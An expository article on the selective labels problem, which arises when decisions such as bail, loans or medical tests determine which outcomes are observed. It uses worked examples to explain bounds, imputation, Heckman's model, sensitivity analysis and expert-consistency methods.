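# The selective labels problem: judging human decisions when outcomes are seen only for the people who were accepted

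## Why outcomes are missing and why it matters

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome needed to judge it. Bail is the standard example. Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court records whether released defendants attend their hearings, but nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have attended if released. A researcher who wants to know whether judges detain the right people therefore has outcomes only for the defendants who were released.

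In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when human decisions determine which of them exist. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, found the same structure outside the courts, in research on diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, lending, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. A hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery if a doctor orders the test, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays if a loan officer grants the loan. In all these fields, a case is accepted if the decision lets us see its outcome (a defendant is released, a patient is tested, an applicant is hired) and rejected otherwise.

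The gap in the data can be large. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear for a required court date. (Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only this risk at the bail hearing; in most other states, they also consider the risk of new crimes.) Because there is no such figure for the 26.4% who were not released, the 15.2% describes only the defendants whom judges chose to release, not New York defendants as a whole.

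### The notation

The auditor is anyone who assesses these decisions afterwards. X stands for the recorded characteristics of a case, which are everything about it in the auditor's data, such as a defendant's charge, criminal record and age. Z stands for private information, the facts about a case that the decision maker sees but that are missing from the auditor's data. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges in New York see how defendants carry themselves and what they are wearing, which is usually what they wore at arrest. The judges also had the full list of charges, while the researchers had details of only the most serious one.

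D is the decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Y* is the potential outcome, which is what would happen if a person were accepted, whether or not they are. It equals 1 if the outcome would be bad, which in the bail case means that the defendant would fail to appear. Y is the observed outcome, which equals Y* when D = 1 and is missing when D = 0.

Some papers record missing outcomes as zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), for instance, defines the observed outcome as the product of the potential outcome and an indicator for selection, so every rejected case is recorded as 0. This is correct as a count of harm done, since a jailed defendant misses no hearings, but it doesn't measure how risky the defendant was.

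A mistaken acceptance means accepting someone who turns out badly, and a mistaken rejection means rejecting someone who would have turned out well. Many papers use the terms false positive and false negative, but which error gets which name depends on what an author codes as positive.

Writing Y* assumes that the outcome depends on the decision a person received, and not on who made it, how they made it, or what they decided about anybody else. D’Amour (2025) states this assumption in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. It seems mostly reasonable for bail. It would fail if, for example, one judge released people outright and another released the same people with electronic monitoring, because "released" would then cover two different treatments.

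The auditor wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the rate at which people with given recorded characteristics would turn out badly if all of them were free to. What the auditor can calculate is P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1), the rate among those whom someone accepted. The first is an average of the accepted and the rejected, weighted by their shares:

P(Y* = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0)

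Every term on the right is in the records except the last one, the failure rate that rejected people would have had. If accepted and rejected people with the same X have the same average potential outcome, the missing term equals the observed failure rate. This assumption is called selection on observables. It fails when the decision depends on Z and Z helps predict Y* beyond what X does. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the example of a judge's impression of a person's demeanour. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model trained on accepted cases then estimates failure rates for people whom a human has already chosen to accept, when the user wanted estimates for everyone.

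### Two judges and 1,000 defendants

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 defendants with identical records, so X is the same for all of them. In court, the judge notices a warning sign in 300 of them, perhaps confused answers about where they live. If released, 50% of these 300 would fail to appear, compared with 10% of the other 700. The judge detains those 300 and releases the rest.

An auditor finds 700 released defendants in the file, of whom 70 missed court, a failure rate of 10%. Releasing everyone would have led to 70 failures among these defendants and 150 among the 300 who were jailed, a rate of 22%. The formula gives the same answer: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22. The auditor also can't see from the file that the other 150 jailed defendants, who had the warning sign too, would have come to court. Jailing them was a mistake, but nobody can tell from the file how many there were or which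 of the 300 they were.

A second hypothetical judge sees another 1,000 defendants of the same kind and detains 300 of them at random. This judge might be drawing lots, or reacting to something unrecorded that has no bearing on whether the defendant will appear in court, such as an ugly jacket. The 700 released defendants are representative of the full 1,000, and 22% of them fail to appear.

| | First judge | Second judge |
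|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 700 |
| Released and failed to appear (in the records) | 70 | 154 |
| Failure rate among the released (in the records) | 10% | 22% |
| Detained, would have failed to appear (not in the records) | 150 | 66 |
| Detained, would have appeared (not in the records) | 150 | 234 |

An auditor who has only the first judge's file sees 1,000 people who look the same, 700 of whom were released and failed at a rate of 10%. Assuming selection on observables, the auditor is likely to conclude that the 300 people in jail would also have failed at 10%, so the judge seems to have jailed 270 people who would have come to court, for no apparent reason. The true number is 150. A court that released everybody based on this analysis would expect 100 missed hearings and get 220. The same reasoning gives the right answer for the second judge's file, but the auditor cannot tell from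 either file which situation it came from.

Ignoring the rejected cases does not solve the problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that in credit scoring, building and testing a model on the accepted applicants as though they were the whole population is called the "known good-bad" approach.

The auditor can do better by comparing the two files, provided the caseloads are similar. Many courts come close to ensuring this through quasi-random assignment, in which a rota or chance determines which judge hears which case. The caseloads are then alike on average in both the recorded characteristics, X, and the unrecorded ones, Z. The similarity in Z is especially valuable because adjusting for X cannot guarantee it. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same courthouse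 in the same month and on the same day of the week. Who heard a case depended on who happened to be working. The judges still differed considerably in leniency, the share of cases that a decision maker accepts. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61%.

The two judges in the example have comparable caseloads and release the same share of defendants, but their failure rates are 10% and 22%. If neither could tell good risks from bad, the rates should be the same. So at least one judge is responding to something that predicts failure and is missing from the data. The auditor can infer this without seeing outcomes for detained defendants, but still cannot tell whether the second judge picks at random. A judge who did worse than random, by tending to jail the reliable defendants, could also have a 22% failure rate if the overall rate were lower.

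Comparing judges also doesn't help where they all agree to detain. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants may be ineligible for release after an arrest for murder. If no judge ever releases people with a certain X, the records contain no outcomes for them, and any estimate of their risk has to be extrapolated from other kinds of people. This would be true even if the auditor knew everything the judge knew.

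### What the records reveal about stricter and more lenient rules

The auditor can use the file to estimate the effect of detaining more people, but not the effect of releasing more. If the first judge's court detained 100 more people, drawn at random from the 700 released, it would prevent about 10 missed hearings, because the file shows that those 100 people missed about 10 between them. If the court instead released 100 of the 300 in jail, the number of extra missed hearings could be anything from 0 to 100. In the example it is about 50, but the file would be the same if it were 5 or 95.

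The asymmetry exists because the result of a rejection is known in advance. A person in jail cannot fail to appear in court, and an applicant without a loan cannot default on it. A decision-maker who accepts a case therefore learns how both choices would have turned out, but after a rejection, the result of accepting remains unknown. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) uses the traditional name for this pattern, "apple tasting", in which a taster who throws an apple away never learns whether it was sound. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) traces the term to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000.

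D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which was right. But for loans that the model would have approved and an officer had refused, there was "no actual loan, and thus no repayment data". Without further assumptions, the uncertainty in comparing the model with the officers grows in direct proportion to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. A lender can therefore learn a great deal from its own files about tightening its standards but very little about extending credit to new people, which presumably interested a microlending company more.

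Most proposed reforms, such as replacing judges' rankings of defendants with a statistical one, would jail some people whom judges now release and release some whom they now jail. Kleinberg and colleagues could measure outcomes directly for the first group. Of the 1% of defendants their model ranked as riskiest, judges had released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Private information held by the judges can't explain this rate away, because these people were released and did miss court. The rate doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, since a judge may knowingly accept a high risk to keep people out of jail. There is no comparable rate for the second group, because nobody can observe whether people who were jailed would have appeared in court if released.

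### Outcomes that are hidden and outcomes that never happen

Outcomes can be missing in two ways, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes in passing. In the first, the outcome exists for everyone but is not observed for people who were rejected. A patient either has a blocked artery or does not, whether or not a doctor tests for it. In the second, the outcome occurs only if the person is accepted. An applicant who never received a loan has neither repaid it nor defaulted, and a defendant who spent the whole period in jail had no chance to keep or break a promise to return to court.

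The algebra is the same for an untested patient and a refused loan applicant, but an auditor can do more about the patient's missing outcome, because a hidden disease may come to light later. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) used data from a hospital emergency department in which 65,854 visits led to neither a stress test nor cardiac catheterisation, the invasive examination that can confirm a blocked artery. In 12.7% of those visits, the patient had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. The researchers acknowledge that this is an imperfect stand-in for the missing test, because a missed blockage need not cause an event within a month and an event can have other causes. It still provides some information about the untested patients. Waiting provides no such information about a refused loan, because repayment can be observed only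 if somebody lends the money.

In college admission and hiring, some information about rejected applicants is often available because they study or work elsewhere. An auditor could look up how they did there, but good grades at one college are only weak evidence of how the same student would have done at another.

For outcomes of the second kind, Y* is also less definite than the notation suggests. "Would this applicant have repaid?" has no answer until someone specifies the loan amount and interest rate. In practice, researchers assume the terms that accepted people received, which is sensible for applicants near the borderline but more speculative for those further from it.

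### Predicting well and deciding well

Researchers usually test a predictive model by checking its predictions against known outcomes that were withheld from it. A common score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For bail, this is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defendant who failed to appear than to a randomly chosen one who appeared. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The New York model scored 0.707, which could be calculated only from released defendants.

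Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a model's AUC among released defendants gives no information about whether the model could improve on the judges' decisions. They imagine a jurisdiction that releases half of its defendants. If the judges sorted people perfectly by risk and released the safer half, even a model with a very high AUC could not improve on their decisions. If the judges released people at random, a model barely better than guessing could help. AUC measures prediction quality by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes among the released. To assess decision quality, we have to compare the model's ranking with the judge's, which draws on both X and Z.

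In the example of the 1,000 defendants, a model that uses only X must give all of them the same score. At a release rate of 70%, it can do no better than pick at random, as the second judge does. Replacing the first judge with the model would raise the number of missed hearings from 70 to 154, while replacing the second would leave it unchanged. The model's AUC is 0.5 on either file. If it were trained on the first judge's file, it would predict a 10% risk for everyone. That is exactly the rate among the defendants that judge released, so a check of the model's accuracy on accepted cases would show no problem.

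A model trained only on patients who were tested can rank untested patients backwards. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would go on to receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models reached AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, for whom the outcome was cardiac events over the next 30 days. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who had cardiac events tended to receive lower risk scores than patients who did not.

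Their explanation is that doctors have private information, which the model lacks. Doctors seldom send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore an unusually sick group, and many have a kind of heart disease that an ECG does not show. A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients learns to treat a normal trace as a sign of danger. This is wrong for untested patients, because those with normal traces mostly lack the other warning signs. The researchers found the same reversal in a simulation with known probabilities, which ruled out estimation error. The AUC in the untested group fell to 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. The hospital comparison is less clean, because the outcome changes along with the patients. But the change of outcome cannot fully explain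 the result. Models trained on types of heart attack that an ECG can reveal scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same 30-day events, so the events were predictable from the traces.

Fairness audits have the same problem. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would turn out well have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that an auditor who calculates this among accepted cases will always find perfect equality, because everyone in the sample was accepted. They prove more generally that, for this standard and two others, zero disparity among the accepted does not imply zero disparity in the population. A lender that accepted equally creditworthy applicants from two groups could appear fair regardless of whom it rejected.

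### An old problem under a new name

Much of this was familiar well before 2017. Econometricians had James Heckman's 1979 selection model, which began as a way to study labour supply, according to *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011). Medical statisticians had been writing about verification bias since the 1970s, personnel psychologists knew a version of the problem as range restriction, and lenders had developed methods of "reject inference". In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) complained that researchers who built classifiers had taken little notice. He argued that in many real problems, perhaps most, the training cases came from a different distribution than the cases the classifier would be used on. A year later, the criminologists Bushway and Smith made a related point about their own field, where data on offenders already reflected how courts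 had treated them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues added a focus on comparing human decisions with a model's. The decision makers who created the gaps in the data are the same people the model is supposed to outperform, and they may have information that the model lacks. The proposed remedy, a method called contraction, relies on some decision makers being more lenient than others.

For decades, psychologists compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules, and the rules usually did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat that result as well established. Kleinberg and colleagues are more cautious. They say those studies largely ignored selective labels, for example by looking only at applicants who had been hired, which makes it hard to judge how robust the findings are.

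## What the case records alone can show

An auditor who has only one court's file must decide what to assume about the missing outcomes. The options range from assuming nothing about the rejected cases to assuming a full statistical model of how the judge decides. Stronger assumptions make the answer more precise but less credible. The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this loss of credibility the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

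### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the auditor assumes nothing about the defendants in jail. The share of them who would have failed to appear must still lie between 0 and 1. Putting these two extremes into the formula for overall risk gives bounds, which are the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the assumptions:

P(Y = 1, D = 1) ≤ P(Y* = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0)

The quantity on the left is the number of released defendants who missed court, divided by the total number of defendants. For the first judge, who detained the 300 people with a warning sign, this is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. That is the overall rate if none of the 300 would have missed court. If all of them would have, the rate is 37%. The true rate in the example, 22%, lies between these bounds. For the second judge, who detained 300 people at random, the bounds are 15.4% and 45.4%, and the true rate is the same.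 For the New York bail data, the bounds are 11.2% and 37.6%.

The distance between the bounds equals the share of cases that the judge rejected. Adding more cases does not reduce it, because a court that hears ten times as many defendants and jails the same share of them also jails ten times as many. Manski distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single number.

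Selective labels are a fairly mild case of missing outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives worst-case bounds for the average effect of a treatment. These bounds are as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest possible outcomes, because each patient's result is known for only one of the two treatments. In bail, only the result of release is missing, and only for the people in jail. The method needs an outcome with a minimum and a maximum. If the outcome were a sum of money with no upper limit, the upper bound would be infinite.

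In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran applied worst-case reasoning to surveys that some people had not answered, but he later gave it up because the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski revived the approach in 1989. Until then, according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), researchers believed they could either identify a number exactly from the data and assumptions or learn nothing of value about it. Cochran's complaint is still the main objection, since a court told that its failure rate would be between 7% and 37% may feel it has learned little. Manski replies that people who disagree about every further assumption can at least agree on the bounds, and that a wide range is an accurate report of what the data contain.

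The bounds are narrower, and so more useful, when the judge rejects few people with a given record. Suppose that a court releases 90% of defendants who have often missed hearings, and that 80% of those it releases miss another. The risk for the whole group is between 72% and 82%, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done. Suppose the court also releases 90% of defendants who have never missed a hearing, and 10% of those released miss one. The risk for that group is between 9% and 19%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the auditor can prove that it would be a mistake to detain the people with clean records and release the others.

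*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this idea for algorithms that affect two groups of people. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no alternative improves accuracy for either group, or fairness, without worsening another of the three. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, which depends on the missing outcomes, and fairness by the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, which does not. The same missing outcomes affect the algorithm under review and all its rivals, so the comparison has to use the same guess about them for every algorithm. The paper gives a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, it shows how to build one replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be.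 The October 2026 draft proves these results but does not yet apply them to real cases.

Such clear verdicts are possible only when the records are informative. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which the records are not enough even to rank two absurd models. The auditor has outcomes for a quarter of the population, half of them good and half bad. One model predicts a good outcome for everybody and the other predicts a bad outcome for everybody, so each is wrong in half of the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the second about 87.5%. If they are all bad, the figures swap.

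A decision maker can still act on a range. One rule Manski favours is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a court considers detaining someone 30% as bad as a missed hearing, and doesn't know how many of the 300 people in jail would appear if released. If it releases them and they all fail to appear, it loses 0.7 of a missed hearing per person compared with detaining them. If it detains them and they would all have appeared, it loses 0.3 per person compared with releasing them. So under this rule it detains them. With the same records, a court that considered detention 60% as bad as a missed hearing would release them.

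### Assuming that the rejected are riskier

Most people would accept that judges are at least trying to jail the riskier defendants. If they succeed on average, then among people with the same record the jailed would have failed at least as often as the released:

P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0) ≥ P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1)

The observed failure rate then becomes the lower bound on overall risk. This narrows the first judge's range from 7%–37% to 10%–37%. The second judge's range becomes 22%–45.4%, and the true risk is exactly 22% because this judge jails people at random.

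The assumption removes only a small, optimistic part of the range. It rules out that the people in jail were safer than those who went home, but it still allows that every one of them would have missed court if released. It therefore doesn't help an auditor show that a judge is jailing too many people.

In medicine the direction is usually the opposite. Doctors order a heart test for patients who worry them, so untested patients are probably less likely to have a blocked artery than tested patients with the same record. The observed rate then becomes the upper bound, which is more helpful. If a hospital tests 5% of a group of patients and finds blockages in 20% of those tested, the worst-case bounds on the group's overall rate are 1% and 96%. If we assume the untested patients are no more likely to have a blockage than the tested ones, the upper bound falls to 20%.

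The records cannot confirm either version. If a judge jailed people for seeming nervous, although nervous people were more likely to come back to court, that would violate the assumption and leave no sign in the file. Lending has a further complication, because applicants can turn down a loan. Those who do may have found a better offer elsewhere, and if so they are probably safer borrowers than those who accept.

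### Filling in the missing outcomes

Selection on observables, which statisticians call "missing at random", is the assumption that people with the same record are equally risky, whether they were accepted or rejected. This is much stronger than assuming a direction, and it reduces the range to a single number, which an auditor can calculate in two ways.

In imputation, the auditor fits a model of failure to the accepted cases, uses it to predict a failure rate for each rejected case, and averages over all cases. In reweighting, the auditor averages outcomes over the accepted cases only, weighting each by 1/P(D = 1 | X). A released defendant whose record leads to release half the time therefore counts twice, once for himself and once for a similar defendant in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss this method, inverse probability weighting, as a standard correction for selective samples.

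Either method corrects for differences that appear in the records. For example, a court might hear 1,000 defendants, half of whom have missed a hearing before. It releases 250 of the 500 with a missed hearing, of whom 30% fail to appear, and 450 of the other 500, of whom 10% fail to appear. The failure rate among all 700 released defendants is 120 out of 700, or 17.1%. Reweighting divides each group's failures by the share of the group that was released. The 75 failures among people with an earlier missed hearing are divided by 0.5, making 150, and the 45 failures among the others are divided by 0.9, making 50. The estimated overall rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The raw figure was too low because the court released a smaller share of the defendants whose records showed a higher risk.

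In the example of the two judges, everyone has the same record, so neither method has any recorded differences to adjust for. For the first judge, imputation predicts that 10% of the 300 people in jail would have failed, and reweighting by 1/0.7 raises the 70 recorded failures to 100. Both methods therefore predict 30 failures among the detained, when the true number would have been 150. For the second judge, both methods correctly predict 66.

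More elaborate versions combine a model of failure with a model of the judge's decisions. The error in the estimate then depends largely on the product of the two models' errors, so two reasonably good models can give a very accurate estimate. This limits the error from fitting the recorded data badly, but it doesn't correct for information missing from the records. Even the most sophisticated estimator would still return 10% for the first judge's file.

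Reweighting also breaks down when the judge almost never releases people with a certain record. If 1 in 100 goes free, that person stands in for 99 others, and a single missed hearing can greatly change the result. If nobody goes free, there is no case to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that we should expect this when experts make the decisions, because the cases they find easiest to reject never produce an outcome. A method that needs a few acceptances of every kind will therefore have too few where the experts are most confident.

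Manski thinks outcomes are rarely missing at random when researchers only observe ordinary decisions. The clear exception is a randomised experiment in which everyone follows instructions and nobody drops out. The second judge is in effect running such an experiment. No real judge claims to decide this way, and judges hold hearings to learn things that are not in the file. The New York bail study used imputation for some of its estimates, then checked how the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

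### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, allows for private information and still produces a single answer. It does so by assuming a particular shape for whatever the records omit. The model has one equation for the decision and one for the outcome:

D = 1 if a + bX + cV + U > 0

Y* = α + βX + ε

U stands for everything outside the records that makes acceptance more likely, and ε for everything outside the records that makes the outcome worse. V is a variable that affects the decision but not the outcome. The original model is for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the amount a lender loses on a loan. The correlation between U and ε, written ρ, represents private information. If judges tend to release people whose hidden characteristics make them safer, ρ is negative.

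Heckman assumed that U and ε follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The average outcome among accepted cases is then

E[Y* | X, V, D = 1] = α + βX + ρσλ

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The correction term λ equals φ(s)/Φ(s), with s = a + bX + cV, φ the height of the standard bell curve at s, and Φ the area to the left of s. It is large for people whose records made acceptance unlikely. The reasoning is that someone who went free despite a record that usually leads to jail probably had something in their favour that the judge saw and the file omits.

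The auditor first estimates the decision equation on all cases, since the file records a decision in each one. This gives a value of λ for each accepted person. The auditor then regresses the outcome on X and λ among the accepted. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and α + βX predicts the average outcome that people with a given record would have if everyone were accepted.

The regression relies mainly on V to separate the effect of private information from the effect of X. Without V, λ depends only on X and is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the regression can barely separate the two effects. Any separation then comes from the slight curve in λ, which exists only because the researcher assumed a bell curve.

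The first judge's file isn't enough to determine the overall failure rate. It contains only two numbers, a 70% release rate and a 10% failure rate among those released. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers use a version of the model in which people fail to appear when a hidden risk score passes a threshold. In this version, a correlation of zero reproduces both numbers and implies an overall failure rate of 10%, but a correlation of about −0.68 reproduces them equally well and implies 22%.

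Now suppose the jail is sometimes full, and on those days the judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants instead of 700. If the additional 200 come at random from the people with the warning sign, failures rise from 70 to 170. Half of the additional people fail, compared with 10% of the original 700, so the auditor can see that the judge has useful private information. Crowding is a suitable V only if it is unrelated to the defendants' risk. If the jail is full because the police have just made a wave of arrests, the defendants on those days may differ in risk from those on other days.

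Even with a perfect V, we never see outcomes for the last 100 defendants, who stay in jail on both kinds of day. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of them could fail, so the overall rate is between 17% and 27%. The model's estimate within this range comes from extending the bell curve. Under a bell curve, risk keeps climbing among the people the judge is least willing to release, so the model predicts more than 80 failures among the last 100 and an overall rate of about 25%. In the example, their true risk is 50%, like that of everyone else with the warning sign, and the overall rate is 22%. The prediction is wrong only because hidden risk in the example has two levels and the model assumes a smooth curve. An auditor could not detect the error from the same data, because the two levels and the smooth curve fit the observed releases equally well.

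### Sensitivity analysis

An auditor can ask how wrong selection on observables would have to be to change a conclusion, rather than assume it holds exactly. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) turns this into a general method by assuming limits on how much riskier or safer rejected people could be than accepted people with the same record. Allowing no difference gives selection on observables, removing the limits gives the worst-case bounds, and the method also covers everything in between.

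A simple version states the limit as a ratio, Γ. If rejected people are exactly Γ times as risky as accepted people with the same record, whose failure rate is μ, then overall risk is

P(Y* = 1 | X) = μ + P(D = 0 | X) × (Γ − 1) × μ

In the first judge's file μ is 10% and the judge detained 30%, so each additional unit of Γ adds 3 percentage points. Suppose a court would release everyone if the failure rate stayed below 15%. The auditor can report that releasing everyone would meet this target unless the people in jail are more than about 2.7 times as risky as those released. The court can then debate whether they are. In the example they are 5 times as risky, so releasing everyone would miss the target.

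The table shows what an auditor would report from each judge's file under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the detained | First judge: overall failure rate | Second judge: overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% | 15.4% to 45.4% |
| At least as risky as the released | 10% to 37% | 22% to 45.4% |
| One to two times as risky | 10% to 13% | 22% to 28.6% |
| Equally risky | 10% | 22% |
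| True rate in the example | 22% | 22% |

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They trained a credit score on the funded loans and estimated how well it would rank all applicants. Assuming selection on observables, they estimated its AUC at 0.637. When they allowed unfunded applicants to be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same record, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. At 0.575, the score would rank applicants only slightly better than guessing.

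They also asked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Among funded loans, its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 24.2% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. The ranges for the two income groups began to overlap once Γ reached 1.69, so the disparity holds for all applicants unless the unfunded were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. But the funded loans showed hardly any disparity by another measure, with an AUC of 0.616 for the poorer applicants and 0.603 for the richer ones. A finding can therefore hold under a wide range of assumptions about the missing outcomes and still depend on the choice of measure.

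The assumptions also affect who would get a loan. The researchers compared the ordinary risk score with a cautious one, which assigned applicants the highest risk they could have if Γ were 2. If the bank funded only the third of applicants rated safest, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Throughout this exercise the researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones. That assumption is questionable in lending, because an application counts as unfunded in their data if the bank refused it or if the applicant declined the offer. The researchers note that an applicant may decline because a competitor has made another offer. If many of the unfunded were good borrowers who went elsewhere, the true figures could fall outside the reported ranges.

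Choosing Γ is harder. Nothing in the file shows whether 1.69 is large, and a researcher who considered a factor of 2 generous would have reported 10% to 13% for the first judge and missed the true 22%. The value of Γ also depends on whether it limits a ratio of probabilities or a ratio of odds. Mansouri uses odds, which prevents any probability from exceeding 1. In the example, the released fail at odds of 1 to 9 and the detained would fail at even odds, so a factor of 5 in probability is a factor of 9 in odds. Other methods limit how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced the decision. Rambachan and colleagues consider limits of this kind harder to judge when many different people made the decisions, but show that they can be translated into limits on the outcomes.

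Mansouri studies tail risk, the average size of a model's worst errors, such as the worst 5%. Missing outcomes are especially troublesome here because the largest errors may be among the cases whose outcomes nobody observed. For a given limit on the odds, Mansouri derives the exact range of tail risk that fits the records, then works out which missing outcomes would be most worth recovering. That depends on how uncertain each outcome is and how much the size of the model's error would change with it. If the error would be below the threshold for a large error either way, recovering the outcome gives the auditor no information about the tail, however uncertain the outcome is.

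To test this, Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of the outcomes, and recovered about 16% of the hidden ones in the recommended order. This removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the recovered cases were chosen at random. The method can help only where the missing outcomes exist, as they do for patients who later went to another hospital but not for refused loans.

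In lending, an auditor may have data on a related outcome for every applicant, including those who were refused. Rambachan and colleagues discuss using defaults on other credit, such as a credit card, to narrow the range of possible default rates for refused loans. Suppose that card default and loan default agree for 90% of accepted applicants, and that 20% of refused applicants default on a card. If the two outcomes agree equally often among the refused, then between 10% and 30% of the refused would have defaulted on the loan. This assumption of equal agreement may be easier to defend than one about the refused applicants' risk, but the records cannot confirm either assumption.

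### Agreement among decision makers

The records include a decision for everyone, even the people who were rejected, and these decisions may contain information about the missing outcomes. If every experienced doctor declines to test a certain kind of patient, perhaps those patients are healthy. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a model should learn from this agreement. They predict the human decision from the records. Where the predicted chance of acceptance is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they treat the experts' rejection as if it were the outcome. For all other cases, they use the observed outcomes.

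The proposal addresses the cases that nobody ever accepts, which reweighting cannot handle. Private information also matters less in these cases. If experts reject people with a certain record at least 95% of the time, then whatever else they learn about those people seldom changes the decision. Cases in which private information does sway the experts fall outside the consistent group, and the method does not reduce the problem there.

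The researchers tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, which the researchers knew only for investigated calls. Adding the workers' rejections made no difference to measured performance on the real data, because rejection could be predicted with near certainty for few calls. It helped considerably on a modified version of the data, but the researchers had constructed the outcomes in that version so that the workers' confident rejections were correct.

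Case records typically contain one decision per case, so nobody can check directly whether two experts would agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address this by estimating how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. A confident prediction that depends on one or two experts may reflect only their habits. The researchers infer that the experts agree if the prediction hardly changes, no matter which expert is given more weight.

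The researchers tested the method on 46,544 hotline referrals. Out-of-home placement is a narrow measure of risk, since many children in danger need help but don't need to be removed from home. A model that learned from placements alone tended to overlook cases in which the investigator confirmed the allegations or the family received services. Adding the call workers' consistent decisions improved the model's performance on those cases and kept most of its ability to predict placement. This is good evidence that call workers recognise kinds of danger that don't appear in the placement records, but it doesn't show that they were right about the calls they rejected, because the researchers could measure performance only on calls that led to an investigation.

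Agreement can also come from a shared prejudice or from a rule. Every judge will jail a defendant whom the law makes ineligible for bail, so their unanimity is no evidence of whether that person would have come to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that nobody can tell a shared insight from a shared error using only records of human decisions. They showed the danger by simulating emergency department triage with 20 experts. A model that used only observed outcomes had an AUC of 0.795. When half of the experts turned away every woman regardless of need, adding the experts' consistent decisions still raised the AUC to 0.816, because the other half disagreed and so the method ignored the bias. When all 20 turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.602.

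Real decision makers may agree less than is ideal for the method. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release people on a personal bond, a promise to return that requires no payment in advance. The magistrates granted a bond in 17.5% of cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates in the analysis, a short decision tree using facts such as age and earlier warrants could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions.

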